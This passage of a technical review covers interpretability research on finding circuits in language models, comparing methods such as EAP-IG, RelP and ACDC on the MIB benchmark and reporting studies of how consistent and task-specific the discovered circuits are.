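Among the original methods, EAP-IG over inputs did best on average. In the competition, the hybrid ensemble, which averages three gradient scores and a learned mask, had the highest CPR on all three model–task pairs it was submitted for. The other entry resamples the prompts and discards connections whose scores keep changing sign. It had some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

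Patching every connection separately measures each effect exactly, but it did poorly on Qwen and on the model with a built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest either that they used too few prompts, because the method is slow, or that separate effects don't predict what happens when many connections are patched at once.

Newer methods have changed the ranking. Arora and colleagues report that RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that JuntaLearner beat the published circuits of another recent method, Matryoshka Attribution, on CMD, kill and net. They used the public test set, so their results aren't directly comparable with the table.

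*MIB* is a weak test of small circuits because both scores give equal weight to equal ranges of k, the fraction of connections kept. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the score, while those with more than half account for 50%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% would worsen its CMD by only about 0.01. The score for random circuits also largely reflects this weighting. If they recover nothing up to k = 0.5, and the benchmark interpolates linearly from there to the full model, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

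EAP-IG, a leading method, can fail when its circuits are small enough that people could hope to understand them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues made EAP-IG circuits as small as their ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits copied with only 2 to 15% accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 88 to 96% for the ACDC circuits.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several measures separately. Its case studies found that measures of faithfulness, overlap with other circuits and usefulness in applications can disagree.

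### Different circuits for the same task

All of these checks are harder to interpret if a task has more than one valid circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this by running the same search on different samples of one task. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band, and a fifth mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits in about 736 GPU-hours.

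The first two columns of figures show the overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections they share as a fraction of all connections in either circuit. The last two show how many percentage points accuracy rose when connections found in only one condition were added to those found in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
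|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Repeating the search with new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. The connections that looked specific to one band helped nearly as much on the others, and only 1 to 2% of them appeared in all three runs.

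The circuits still shared a core. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. The connections found in all five did not, and in Pythia-1.4B they recovered only 14%. Previous-token heads were especially common in this smaller set, as were induction heads in the larger models, as expected from the known copying mechanism.

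Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or take it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave much the same result as copying, with circuits that differed but mostly worked across bands.

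### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani compared circuits across individual prompts and across tasks. The tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the two ARC sets. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They did this for heads and MLP blocks, and again for single neurons, in all five of their models.

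Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was tested by removing circuits, which meant setting their components to zero, and comparing the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing another task's circuit.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
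| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Removing them usually did more damage than removing random components of the same types, but they also mattered to other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent, and sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried in Gemma 2 2B, gave similar results.

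There were exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI didn't affect accuracy on IOI. The heads and blocks that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit were quite specific to addition, since removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

### Unreliable searches or variants of one mechanism?

The search methods may be unreliable. In Li and Subramani's results, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task.

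A shortlist from one method and one sample of prompts is a risky basis for a longer search, because it can build that method's biases into the result. A first stage that selects whole MLP blocks may also pick nearly the same blocks for every task. The search would then be smaller but no better focused on components specific to the behaviour. Agreement with a single reference circuit would be poor evidence that a pruning heuristic works.

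Bayat Makou and colleagues favour the other interpretation, that the circuits are variants of one mechanism described in too much detail. If several connections can do the same job, ACDC keeps some and discards others, and small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps. Li and Subramani similarly suggest that the components shared between tasks may be general-purpose, which would make them worth studying in themselves.

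On this view, pruning is less risky, because a heuristic can discard many connections as long as it keeps one working version of the circuit. Researchers should then judge the heuristic by whether its circuits work on other samples, not by whether they share the same connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. The resulting circuit may still omit backup mechanisms, in which case it can explain how the model normally performs the task but not what happens when parts of the model are damaged.

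The copying results support the second interpretation, though only for simple tasks in fairly small models. They don't show whether the model has several separate routes or one route that ACDC can trim in different ways. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, but that doesn't rule out a separate route. In the three-component example, removing {S, P} also reduces the margin to zero, even though B can replace P. To settle the question, researchers would have to remove only the parts that differ between two circuits.

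It is less clear that the second interpretation applies to neurons. Low consistency could mean that different neurons do the same job on different prompts, or that the prompts need different computations. Testing whether the neurons found for one prompt are enough for another would help distinguish these possibilities.
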